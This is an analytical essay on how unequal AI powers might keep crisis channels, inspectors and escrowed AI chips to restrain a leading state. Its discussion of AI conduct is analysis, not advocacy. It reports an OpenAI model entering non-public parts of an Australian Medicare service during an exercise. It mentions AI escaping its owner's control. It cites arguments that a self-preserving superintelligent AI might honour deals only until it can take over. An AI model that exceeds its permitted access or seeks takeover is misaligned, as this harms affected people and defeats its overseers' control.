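The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which some messages between the leaders took many hours to arrive. The line connected teleprinters, not the red telephones shown in films. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate and think. Operators sent test messages around the clock so they would soon notice a broken line.

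American and Soviet leaders first used the Moscow–Washington hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that US aircraft were flying towards the area to investigate. The Soviet navy had ships nearby and might otherwise have wondered what the aircraft were going to attack.

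In 1987 the two countries added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which operate around the clock and exchange routine notices about missiles. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, suggests them as a model for the AI channel, provided the new channel avoids their limitations. Since 2013 the centres have also been able to handle questions about cyber incidents. The Obama administration used that link in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the US election. Russian hackers had already stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails by then, so Washington could use the channel only to complain about an offence it had not prevented.

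China and the United States have had less success. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would talk to him. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. The two countries agreed on a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, but in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's call.

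AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, who writes that no Chinese official wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have chosen a response, which can take days. Better equipment would not solve that problem. In 2023, China's defence ministry gave another reason for refusing to talk, saying that the United States had not created a proper atmosphere, so the refusal was also a protest.

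In both incidents the country that did not answer had the weaker armed forces. Weak states, like strong ones, can have reasons to stay silent. Chinese analysts have long argued that a reliable hotline would make American forces more willing to take risks near China's coast. A weaker AI power might likewise stay silent because it worried that a quick, honest answer would show its rival how little it knew.

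### Residents at the missile plants

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further than a hotline by letting each side station inspectors at the gates of one of the other's factories. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For 13 years, the Americans could keep up to 30 resident inspectors at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets could keep the same number at Magna in Utah.

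The Votkinsk plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, so the American inspectors checked departing vehicles large enough to carry an SS-20. They could measure the loads and occasionally have a missile canister opened. The Soviets watched Magna because it had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

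An annex to the treaty gave the inspectors much of the protection that the Vienna Convention gives diplomats. The host could not arrest them, search their living quarters or read their papers. The inspectors had to obey local law and stay out of the host's internal affairs. Without this protection, the host could have arrested any inspector who was about to report a violation.

The inspectors were still in place when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and they stayed until 2001. By then Russia had become far poorer than the United States and its conventional forces had decayed, yet neither side had expelled the other's inspectors. This is evidence that a technical mission can survive a large shift in power, but only modest evidence, because Russia kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the United States.

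Resident inspectors also see only the place where they live. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. A manufacturer in Yekaterinburg, different from the one the inspectors had monitored, had developed that missile.

### The quarrel over embassy transmitters

The inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna had matching rights that both sides could use. Delegates to the 1961 Vienna conference argued over the right to operate a radio transmitter in an embassy, a right that only some states could use.

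An embassy with a transmitter could send coded messages home directly, while other embassies relied on couriers or on the host's telegraph office, which could delay a telegram or cut the service in a crisis. The technically advanced states therefore wanted to use their transmitters freely. The states that feared propaganda broadcasts had no transmitters, so they would have gained little from the same right abroad.

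For most diplomatic privileges, a government that restricts foreign diplomats has to expect the same restriction on its own. This reciprocity gave little protection to transmitters, because a state that had none could support strict controls without losing anything, and the advanced states could not threaten to retaliate in kind.

The final compromise requires the host's consent to the equipment, so weaker states could refuse it, but they gained no right to enter an embassy and look for it. The advanced states were much stronger than most of the others, but they wanted a treaty that nearly every state would sign, which gave the weaker states some bargaining power.

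A government might want a similar veto over powerful AI systems in foreign embassies, though existing law does not provide one. It would be less useful than the veto over radio transmitters was in 1961, because an embassy needed a large aerial to transmit by radio, but its staff can use an AI system hosted in their home country over an ordinary encrypted link. A rule about AI would have to cover how the embassy uses the system, which is much harder for the host to observe than an aerial.

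### Requirements when one side is far ahead

No government has had to run an incident channel with a rival whose AI was far better than its own. The requirements below are therefore inferences, although the precedents support parts of them. Suppose an AI system from the stronger country has got into the weaker country's power grid. The weaker government wants to know within minutes whether this is an attack, an accident or the work of a third party.

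#### Resident technical staff

Each government could station a few engineers at the other's incident centre, with the protections that inspectors had under the INF Treaty. The engineers would know their counterparts, and could ask to see a suspect system's logs instead of relying on a written denial. The treaty is good evidence that rivals can accept such residents at a sensitive site.

It is weaker evidence that the residents would find out what they needed to know. A missile is too big to hide in a small van and has to leave the factory by road or rail, whereas an AI model is a file that its owner can copy to another building in minutes. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals about AI, Patell and Guest (2026) note that a rival would also have to rule out powerful systems that nobody had told it about. A dozen engineers in one room could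 not rule out such systems.

The weaker side's residents might also fail to understand what they saw, and the stronger side might worry that they would learn how to build better models. Both problems are reasons to give the residents a narrow job, such as helping to establish the facts of a particular incident, without general access to the laboratories. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, similarly thinks that cooperation in the US–China talks could begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes.

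#### Messages that the stronger side's AI cannot read or forge

The weaker side's resident diplomats have to report home in confidence, and their government has to know that the reports are real. If the stronger side can break its rival's codes, it can read those reports. It might also imitate an official's voice or writing well enough to send false ones.

The 1963 hotline used an encryption method whose security does not depend on which side is better at breaking codes. Suppose the sender and receiver share a secret list of random digits. The sender adds one of them to each digit of the message and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so a message digit of 7 and a secret digit of 8 give 5. An eavesdropper who sees the 5 learns nothing about the message digit, however clever they are, because any of the ten digits could have produced it and the secret digits are all equally likely.

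This is called a one-time pad. The list has to be random and as long as the message, and nobody may use it twice. The Soviet Union reused some of its pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

A one-time pad hides a message but does not protect it from tampering. If the eavesdropper knows that the original digit was 7, changing the 5 to a 6 will make the receiver read 8. To prevent this, the two ends can also share two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and *p* − 1, where *p* is a large prime number. The sender treats the message as a number *m* smaller than *p* and attaches a tag:

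**t = am + b, keeping only the remainder after division by p**

The receiver does the same calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. A forger who has seen one message and its tag still cannot tell which of the *p* possible values of *a* is right, and each value would give a different tag for any other message. The forger therefore has a 1 in *p* chance of guessing the right tag, or about one in a trillion if *p* is about a trillion. The sender needs a new *a* and *b* for each message, and longer messages need a slightly more complicated version.

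Under the 1963 agreement, each government prepared the tapes of secret numbers for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital. An AI channel would also need its secret numbers delivered, and they could travel in an unopened diplomatic bag to an inviolable embassy.

The cipher does not protect the machines at either end. A stronger rival that could break into the computer where an official types the message would probably not bother with the cipher. The weaker side would therefore want simple equipment that it had built itself and never connected to another network. It would also have to trust that nobody had secretly copied the tapes on the way, so the host's respect for the diplomatic bag would matter more than it does for ordinary embassy mail.

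#### Limits on manipulation

Even a secure channel could harm the weaker side if the stronger side used it to manipulate the people at the other end. An advanced AI system could study years of an official's messages and work out which argument or show of sympathy was most likely to influence them. Under Article 41 of the Vienna Convention, diplomats must not interfere in the host's internal affairs, but they are allowed to persuade, and the line between persuasion and manipulation is unclear.

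If the two governments banned AI-written messages and psychological profiles of each other's staff, the weaker side would have no good way to check that its rival was complying. It could protect itself better by limiting what it reads. For example, if the first warning has to be a form with six questions and four permitted answers to each, only 4,096 (4⁶) messages are possible. The form leaves no room for flattery, and the weaker side can plan its response to the main types of message in advance.

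AsiaOne reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline on which a government could say that its AI had acted by accident or without permission, or that it did not yet know what had happened. Jiang fears that one country's defensive system might react automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the reaction for an attack.

The stronger side can still lie on a form by choosing "accidental" after a deliberate attack, and a form leaves no room for negotiation. For longer exchanges, the weaker government could have several people read each message separately and rotate them often, so that its rival has less time to study any of them. These precautions would slow the conversation, so they suit the days after an incident better than the first few minutes.

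#### A reason to answer

The stronger side could still ignore the call. In the worked example from the theories of immunity, the stronger host broke its promise because its channel with the weaker country was worth only 0.5 a year to it. With the other numbers unchanged, the promise would hold if the channel were worth at least 1 a year, since 9 × 1 + 1 equals the 10 that the host would gain by breaking it. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the weaker side has to make the channel more useful to the stronger one.

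A weaker country may be able to give a stronger one reasons to keep a channel open by offering information. If the stronger country's AI system has escaped its owner's control, the weaker country may be the first to see what the system is doing on the weaker country's networks. A weaker country with nuclear weapons can also offer reassurance about them during a confusing incident. These reasons would weaken if the stronger country could watch every network itself and no longer feared the weaker country's weapons.

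The two governments could also agree in advance on what happens if a call goes unanswered. For example, if nobody answers within 30 minutes, the weaker government could shut down the suspect system on its own territory, and the stronger would have promised not to treat this as a hostile act. An owner who wanted to keep the system running would then have a reason to answer. No existing hotline is known to work this way, and the stronger government could break this promise too.

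Freeman's explanation of China's silence suggests a more modest rule. Each government could authorise its duty officers to confirm, without waiting for their leaders, that they have received a warning and are looking into it. The other side would then know that someone had read its message, although the reply would not settle whether there had been an attack.

### Companies as parties

In the United States and China, companies develop most of the leading AI systems. A government that receives a warning about one of these systems may have to call the company to find out what happened. That could take hours, so a channel between foreign ministries would probably need to include the companies' engineers.

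Governments already send diplomats to technology companies. In 2017 Denmark appointed Casper Klynge as its first technology ambassador, with an office in Silicon Valley and staff in Copenhagen and Beijing. Danish officials argued that the largest companies had more influence on Danish life than many countries did. Denmark was much weaker than the companies in one respect, because they could refuse to see the ambassador and lose little. Klynge complained that some companies were slow to engage. He left in 2020 to work for Microsoft, and Denmark appointed a successor. The European Union opened an office in San Francisco in 2022.

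The American government protects these envoys from arrest. A company cannot grant immunity, because it has no police or courts to exempt anyone from. It can only offer access, perhaps by contract, and can withdraw it without breaking diplomatic law.

A company's own staff abroad have no immunity either. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition voting app from their stores after the Russian authorities reportedly threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. A government that could threaten a company's incident engineers in this way could influence what they reported. To protect engineers living abroad, their home government would probably have to accredit them as members of its mission, which would also make it answerable for their conduct.

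An incident in Australia shows why a foreign government might want a direct line to a company. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Australia is a close ally of the United States, but a rival government that discovered such an intrusion on its own, and heard nothing from the company, might have assumed that Washington was responsible.

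Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go. A company could therefore cause a crisis between governments without acting for either of them, and saying so might not end the crisis.

### What assurances are worth

An incident channel is meant for particular events, but a weaker country would also want to know how its rival intends to use its lead more broadly. Patell and Guest consider the hardest case, in which the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all its rivals and keep doing so. They do not think such a lead is certain to be possible, but rivals who feared it might attack first.

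They see four uses for diplomacy before that point. Regular contact gives rivals some evidence about American intentions. It can draw attention to shared interests, such as using AI against disease. It provides the meetings and working relationships through which governments can negotiate and monitor stronger commitments. It also lets the United States find out whether its rivals believe it and whether they are considering an attack.

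Their main objection is that private assurances are cheap talk, meaning statements that a government can make without giving anything up. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the United States would use its advantage aggressively. An aggressive government would promise restraint just as readily as a peaceful one, so the promise leaves the rival's estimate at 40 per cent.

Years of contact might do better. Suppose that aggressive officials would let something revealing slip 60 per cent of the time, while peaceful officials would say something that sounded just as bad 5 per cent of the time. If the rival's diplomats hear nothing alarming, their estimate should fall to

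**(0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 22 per cent**

Such a fall could matter. Patell and Guest argue that rivals may need only enough reassurance to keep them from starting a war. If the rival in this invented example would attack at anything above 30 per cent, the contact would have prevented an attack.

AI could also make the contact less informative. If an AI system coached the aggressive officials so well that they let something slip only 10 per cent of the time, the rival's estimate would fall only to about 39 per cent. This further inference suggests that conversation becomes weaker evidence just when the rival most needs it. Evidence that is harder to stage, such as what resident engineers see, would then be more useful.

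Intentions can also change. An honest government may promise restraint and then lose an election, or its leaders may become more ambitious once they have the power. Patell and Guest think continuing diplomacy helps a little because it keeps the evidence up to date. A rival cannot learn from it how people will behave in a position that nobody has ever held. They therefore treat diplomacy as a complement to commitments that the stronger side would lose something by breaking, such as assets held in escrow.

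## Mutual exposure between unequal AI powers: what the stronger side could put at risk

A government that puts assets in escrow hands them to a third party, who gives them back only if the government keeps a promise. Patell and Guest think the United States might need something like this if it gained a decisive strategic advantage from AI, because its rivals could no longer punish it themselves. The United States would promise only not to use AI to threaten another country's survival, and could still keep its lead and compete as hard as it liked.

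Rivals would want to know whether the promise would still hold once the United States was far stronger. Losing $100 billion would hurt an American government today, but it might hardly matter after AI had multiplied the size of the economy. The government's aims could also change after an election, or once its leaders had that much power.

Even a small risk of such a change could lead to war. Suppose a preventive war would do the rival 20 units of harm, while losing its sovereignty would do it 100. If there is a chance *p* that a peaceful United States will turn aggressive, waiting does the rival 100*p* units of harm on average. It therefore does better to attack if it thinks *p* is above 20 per cent.

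### Why spending money proves little

Patell and Guest show why a government would not reassure anyone here if it tried to signal good intentions by spending heavily on something generous, such as hospitals in rival countries. Economists call this spending a sunk cost, because the money is gone whatever the government does later.

Suppose the United States would lose 20 units of value from a preventive war, and dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a peaceful one. The peaceful government would give up as much as 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would give up as much as 70, because avoiding the war also gets it dominance. The aggressive government will therefore make any sacrifice the peaceful one is willing to make, so the rival can't use the sacrifice to tell which kind of government it faces.

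Spreading the payments over many years, as with the upkeep of a foreign military base, gives the government no reason to keep its promise, because it owes them either way.

A public promise is better in principle, because the government loses its reputation only if it breaks its word. In this example, the damage to its reputation would have to be worth at least 50 to restrain the aggressive government. Patell and Guest doubt that it would be. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other governments usually punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate later, but a country with a decisive advantage might not need their cooperation. It would still lose something by ruling over resentful countries instead of prospering as an admired one, but probably not enough to restrain it.

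### How escrow would work

Escrow avoids these problems because the government gets its assets back, or keeps the use of them, only by behaving well. In Patell and Guest's model, a government would hand over the assets whether or not it was peaceful, since the rival would otherwise attack. Either kind of government would then keep the promise if the assets were worth at least as much to it as dominance. Escrow therefore does not reveal whether a government is peaceful, but the rival does not need to work that out.

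They find computing power the most promising asset. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it had little control over, and use them remotely to train and run its models. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

Placing chips abroad partly solves the problem of when to return the assets, because chips can stay there indefinitely while their owner goes on using them. If the holder had to return the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait for that date and break its promise the next day. Toyotomi Hideyoshi could send his mother to a weaker lord for a few weeks because he needed trust only briefly, but a rival of the United States would need reassurance for as long as the American lead lasted. Alternatively, the holder could return the assets some years after American AI reaches an agreed level,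 which would give rivals time to catch up or to negotiate a new international order.

The size of the escrow is harder to settle. Congress would be unlikely to approve an enormous one, while a small one would not restrain an aggressive government. An amount that seems large now may look trivial after AI has made the country much richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the escrow as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips lose value as better ones appear, so the United States would have to keep replacing them.

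A government strong enough to crush its rivals might also be strong enough to take its assets back. If the holder could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, the United States would have to strike its rival and the holder at the same moment, which is harder than striking the rival alone. Remote access would weaken this defence, because American hackers could get in through the connection American engineers used to reach the chips. The holder would want a simple physical way to destroy the chips without relying on a computer.

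The holder might also be too frightened to act. Patell and Guest consider replacing the holder with an automatic mechanism, such as a switch that cuts the power to important American military data centres when sensors detect an American first strike. A rival might then try to fool the sensors, and the more the United States stood to lose, the more certain it would want to be that they couldn't be fooled. Patell and Guest compare the idea to the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran, under which the sanctions return unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used that procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so even an automatic penalty may need governments willing to carry it out.

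The most reliable promise would be one the United States could not break. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and AI systems that refuse to help destroy another country's sovereignty even when their operators ask. A rival would have to be confident that the restrictions worked, that nobody could remove them, and that the United States had no other powerful weapons or AI systems that lacked them. Nobody yet knows how to provide that assurance. Escrow is easier to check because the holder can count the chips.

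### How large the escrow would have to be

The condition for restraint from the theories of immunity gives a rough idea of the size. Let H be the value to the leading country of the assets in escrow, and let q be the chance that the holder would seize or destroy them after a breach, before the leader could get them back. H replaces L, the loss that the victim could inflict by itself. The leader keeps its promise when

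**g ≤ δv/(1 − δ) + qH**

In the earlier example, the stronger side would gain 10 by breaking its promise and lose a channel worth 4.5 in total. The escrow has to cover the remaining 5.5, so H must be at least 5.5/q. The table also includes a gain of 100, which might be possible if the stronger side could dominate its rival completely.

| Gain from breaking the promise | Escrow needed if q = 0.9 | If q = 0.5 | If q = 0.2 |
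|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1 | 11 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 106.1 | 191 | 477.5 |

If q is 0.5, a tenfold increase in the gain requires about 17 times as large an escrow, because the value of the channel covers almost half of the smaller gain but less than 5 per cent of the larger one. A growing lead in AI would probably both raise g and lower q, since the holder would have more reason to fear the leader and less chance of stopping it.

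The choice of holder would therefore matter as much as the choice of assets. A close American ally might depend too much on the United States to seize the chips. China would be much more willing to seize them, perhaps without cause, and the United States has spent years trying to keep its best chips out of Chinese hands. A neutral country would be more acceptable to both sides but might be easy to intimidate. The leader could divide the chips among several countries. This would not change the average loss if each country were equally likely to seize its share, but to take all the chips back by force, the leader would have to act against every country at once.

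An honest leader would also worry about losing its assets by mistake. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that the holder wrongly seized an escrow worth 191, the leader would expect to lose 3.8 a year, far more than the 0.5 a year it gets from its diplomatic channel with the weaker country. It would agree to the escrow only to gain something much more valuable than the channel, such as avoiding a war.

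A smaller escrow might prevent that war, even if it could not guarantee good behaviour. Suppose the rival thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the leader would gain 10 by breaking its promise, and a 15 per cent chance that it would gain 100. With no escrow, the leader would break its promise in either case. With an escrow of 11 and a q of 0.5, it would do so only if the gain were 100. The rival's chance of losing its sovereignty falls to 15 per cent, below the 20 per cent at which it would attack in the earlier example.

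### Data centres that a rival could sabotage

Rivals may already be able to attack a leading AI power's data centres, whether or not it chooses to expose them. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, based a theory of deterrence on this exposure. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

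In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. A superpower would probably threaten to sabotage the rival's most dangerous projects before that happened. The two sides could make this impulse into a stable form of deterrence if they took the right precautions. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney says the likely methods of sabotage are cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

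This kind of exposure gives the weaker side some power while it still has time to use it. But before sabotaging an AI project, the weaker side has to predict that the project would become intolerable if it continued. A government whose embassy has been raided doesn't need a forecast, because it knows that the host broke the rule.

Critics of mutual sabotage have concentrated on the difficulty of knowing when a strike is warranted. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because it has a clear red line, since everyone recognises a nuclear attack. An AI model can improve gradually, with no obvious moment at which a rival should strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that governments would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes, so they might overlook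 a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

The leader's security would also have to be strong enough to stop terrorists or criminals from stealing the most powerful models, but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). No leader would want to leave its defences that weak, and better AI might help it improve them. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, rivals could deter the leader only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable and might lead to nuclear war.

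Some rivals might risk war. Katzke and Futerman write in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a country that feared for its survival might attack American data centres and chip factories in the hope that the war would stay limited. Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage deterrence partly by arguing that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja have not considered whether a leading state could deliberately build that trust. Sabotage might restrain a leading state while its projects were still vulnerable. An escrow might restrain it afterwards, provided that it had handed over the assets before its rivals lost the ability to threaten it.

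### AI campuses on foreign soil

American companies have already put valuable computers within reach of a much weaker adversary. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, describes this as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

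Iran struck the data centers in retaliation for an American and Israeli attack (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). Their exposure had not prevented the United States from attacking, perhaps because it had too little at stake in them. The strikes disrupted banking, ride-hailing and payments across the Gulf for more than 24 hours (Small Wars Journal, 2026), so much of the harm fell on people who had no say in American policy.

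RUSI thinks Iran probably wanted to damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest and to put economic pressure on President Trump. Iran may also have hoped to learn whether the buildings supported American or Israeli forces, though it is unlikely to have known this already. Amazon advised its customers to move their work to data centres outside the region. When customers can move their work, the company still loses the building and the chips, but the customers lose much less, so the building is worth less as a hostage.

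In April Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a video with satellite images of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, a project that Small Wars Journal values at $30 billion. He said Iran would strike it if the United States carried out Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. Iran was using the campus much as a medieval ruler would have used a hostage, except that nobody had handed it over. The threat's effect on American decisions is hard to judge, because Iran was also doing far more economic damage by closing the Strait of Hormuz.

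The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* reports that the first part of the campus will use one gigawatt of power, within a planned American-Emirati site of five gigawatts, and predicts that the Gulf states will keep building. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) found that investors also expected the UAE to stay active, but thought businesses would spread their data over more places, including Europe. That would put less at risk at each site.

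A site of this kind differs from Patell and Guest's escrow in that the UAE never agreed to let Iran punish the United States by bombing a building in Abu Dhabi. If the UAE were the holder, it could cut off the power or send in the police without hurting anyone. But it depends on the United States for weapons and chips, so q might be very low.

### Supplies that weaker states control

The leading countries in AI still need things they cannot make. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. China dominates the processing of rare earths, metals needed for electronics and weapons. In October 2025, China announced broad export controls on these metals, then suspended the controls for a year as part of a truce with the United States.

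A threat to cut off supplies does not require the leader to hand anything over, and it is easy to carry out in small steps. However, it works slowly, because the leader would keep the chips and machines it already had. The leader would also start looking for another supplier.

Suppose a supply is worth 3 a year to the leader, and the weaker country would certainly cut it off after a breach. With δ at 0.9, the leader would lose 3 × (0.9 + 0.81) ≈ 5.1 if it went without the supply for two years. Adding the 4.5 for the lost channel gives 9.6, just short of the 10 the leader would gain, so it would still break its promise. If the leader needed three years to replace the supply, it would lose about 11.8 in total and keep its promise. The weaker country is protected only as long as its product is hard to replace, and better AI might help the leader replace it sooner.

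The weaker country may not be free to use its position either. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, largely because of pressure from the United States, which used a Dutch chokepoint against its own rival.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a set of servers that one government keeps in another country under diplomatic-style protection. Estonia signed the first data embassy agreement with Luxembourg in 2017, so that it could keep running the state from abroad if an invader or a cyberattack disabled its computers at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the server rooms without Estonia's consent. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would offer foreign governments a similar arrangement.

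Data embassies already put a government's computers on foreign soil, but their inviolability makes them unsuitable as escrow. The holder of an escrow must have the right to seize the assets after a breach, and the host of a data embassy has promised never to do so. Luxembourg could still send police into the Estonian data embassy it hosts, as any host could raid any embassy, but it would then be the one breaking the rules. Estonia's servers would also make a poor hostage because they hold copies, and Estonia would still have the originals.

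Two governments could agree to protect the leader's chips until it broke its promise, and to let the host seize them afterwards. Someone would have to decide whether a breach had occurred. If the host decided, it could invent one, which is the usual objection to exceptions from diplomatic immunity. If both governments had to agree, the leader could deny the breach. A panel from several countries might do better, as long as it could reach a decision before the leader took the chips back.

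### Work that the weaker side could withhold

A strong party can steal what a weak party has already made, but not what the weak party hasn't made yet. The economist Thompson (2026) builds an argument on this in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, which imagines a superintelligent AI that wants to make paperclips, cares nothing for people, and needs zinc that they own. The same reasoning could apply to a dominant country that wanted something from a weak one.

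Suppose first that the AI expects to be around for a long time and that nobody can escape it. If it steals everything, it gets 10 this year but only 2 in each later year, because people stop producing much. If it takes a moderate share, it gets 6 every year. Moderation pays when the discounted loss from later years is at least as large as the extra gain now:

**δ × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6**

So the AI does best to hold back if δ is at least one half. Thompson thinks a superintelligent AI would easily be this patient, since it would not grow old. If there were several such AIs, people could also move to the one that took least, and a weak country might similarly turn to the leader's main competitor. This is better than plunder, but a country that pays whatever a stronger one demands has lost much of the sovereignty that diplomacy is supposed to protect.

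Thompson's hardest case is an AI that will deal with people only once. If they produce a large surplus, the AI will take it, so they produce just enough to live on and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. The AI can trust the offer because it is strong enough to take what the people have if they fail to deliver. This strategy comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

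Suppose the zinc is worth 5 to the AI after paying for it, and the AI could get 3 by ignoring people and using its time elsewhere. Because it has to wait for delivery, it values the trade at 5β, where β is the weight it gives to value received at that later date. It will pay in advance if 5β is at least 3, so β must be at least 0.6. The people need no army, ally or court, because they can withhold their future work.

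Bengio, Cohen and colleagues are much less hopeful in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They think deals generally last when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. An AI bent on preserving itself might make a deal while it was weak and keep it only until it could take over. They accept that a predator has a reason not to wipe out its prey. But AI companies design their systems to do the work that people do, so Bengio and colleagues think a better comparison is an invasive species, which competes with native species for the same niche and doesn't need them.

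The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the stronger side still wants what the weaker side can produce. Thompson answers that it would, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can produce 10 tonnes of zinc or 100 engineering designs in a day, while a person can produce 1 tonne or 1 design. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 10 designs for each tonne of zinc it produces, while the person gives up only 1. Both sides gain if the AI buys zinc from people at 5 designs a tonne and uses its machines for engineering.

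This works while machines are scarce. If the AI can build as many as it wants, it doesn't have to take one away from engineering to get zinc. Its choice then depends on which use of land and energy produces more. Suppose a machine needs the land and energy that would support five people. The people would produce 5 tonnes of zinc a day and the machine would produce 10, so the AI would gain more from having the land than from trading with the people living on it.

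Cheap AI labour also changes Thompson's condition, because it increases what the AI can get by ignoring people. If that payoff rises from 3 to 4.5 while the trade is still worth 5, β has to be at least 0.9. Once the payoff reaches 5, no amount of patience is enough, because β is always less than 1. Thompson's result depends on trade being worth more to the AI than doing without people, and sufficiently cheap AI labour would make that false.

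Thompson accepts that an AI might become self-sufficient. It would then have little reason to steal, but it might still harm people as a side effect, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, but this seems unlikely to work because an AI that needs nothing from people has no obvious use for their payment.

For now, AI still depends on people to mine metals, build power stations and repair machines. A weaker country's labour would keep some bargaining value as long as robots could not do these jobs cheaply. Its land and minerals might stay valuable for longer, but they already exist, unlike future work, so a stronger country could take them. Cheap AI labour would therefore tend to leave the weaker country holding mainly what is easiest to seize.

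### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

A country has little reason to accept limits on its power once it has won, but it may be more willing while it could still lose. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that the United States and China could agree now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that each should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it.

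A guaranteed 20 per cent share and a 20 per cent chance of everything give the same share on average, so the argument works only if a country cares more about its first 20 per cent than about its last. If the value of a share is its square root, for example, the guaranteed share is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45 and the gamble is worth 0.2 × √1 = 0.2.

The likely winner has less to gain from an agreement, but it might still want one. Suppose that the winner would keep 80 per cent and give the loser 20 per cent. A country that has a chance *p* of winning does better to sign if

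**p√0.8 + (1 − p)√0.2 ≥ p**

This holds until *p* reaches about 81 per cent. Above that, the favourite would rather risk losing than sign. The square root is an arbitrary choice, and leaders who badly wanted to dominate would refuse at a much lower *p*. But the calculation shows that the countries do not need to be evenly matched when they sign, provided the stronger one is still worried about losing.

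Katzke and Futerman give another reason to think agreement is possible before a winner emerges. They think two well-informed governments would face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer that both hold back, and would race only if it expected the other to race. Evidence that a rival was holding back, which inspectors might provide, would then matter more than a threat of punishment.

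Signing early makes governments more willing to promise, but it does not make the winner keep its word. As MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge, the winner's incentive to share disappears once superintelligence exists. Both countries would therefore have to put their assets in escrow while each still thought it might lose. They would also have to agree in advance how the escrow would grow as AI made the winner richer, because by then the winner could refuse to add to it.
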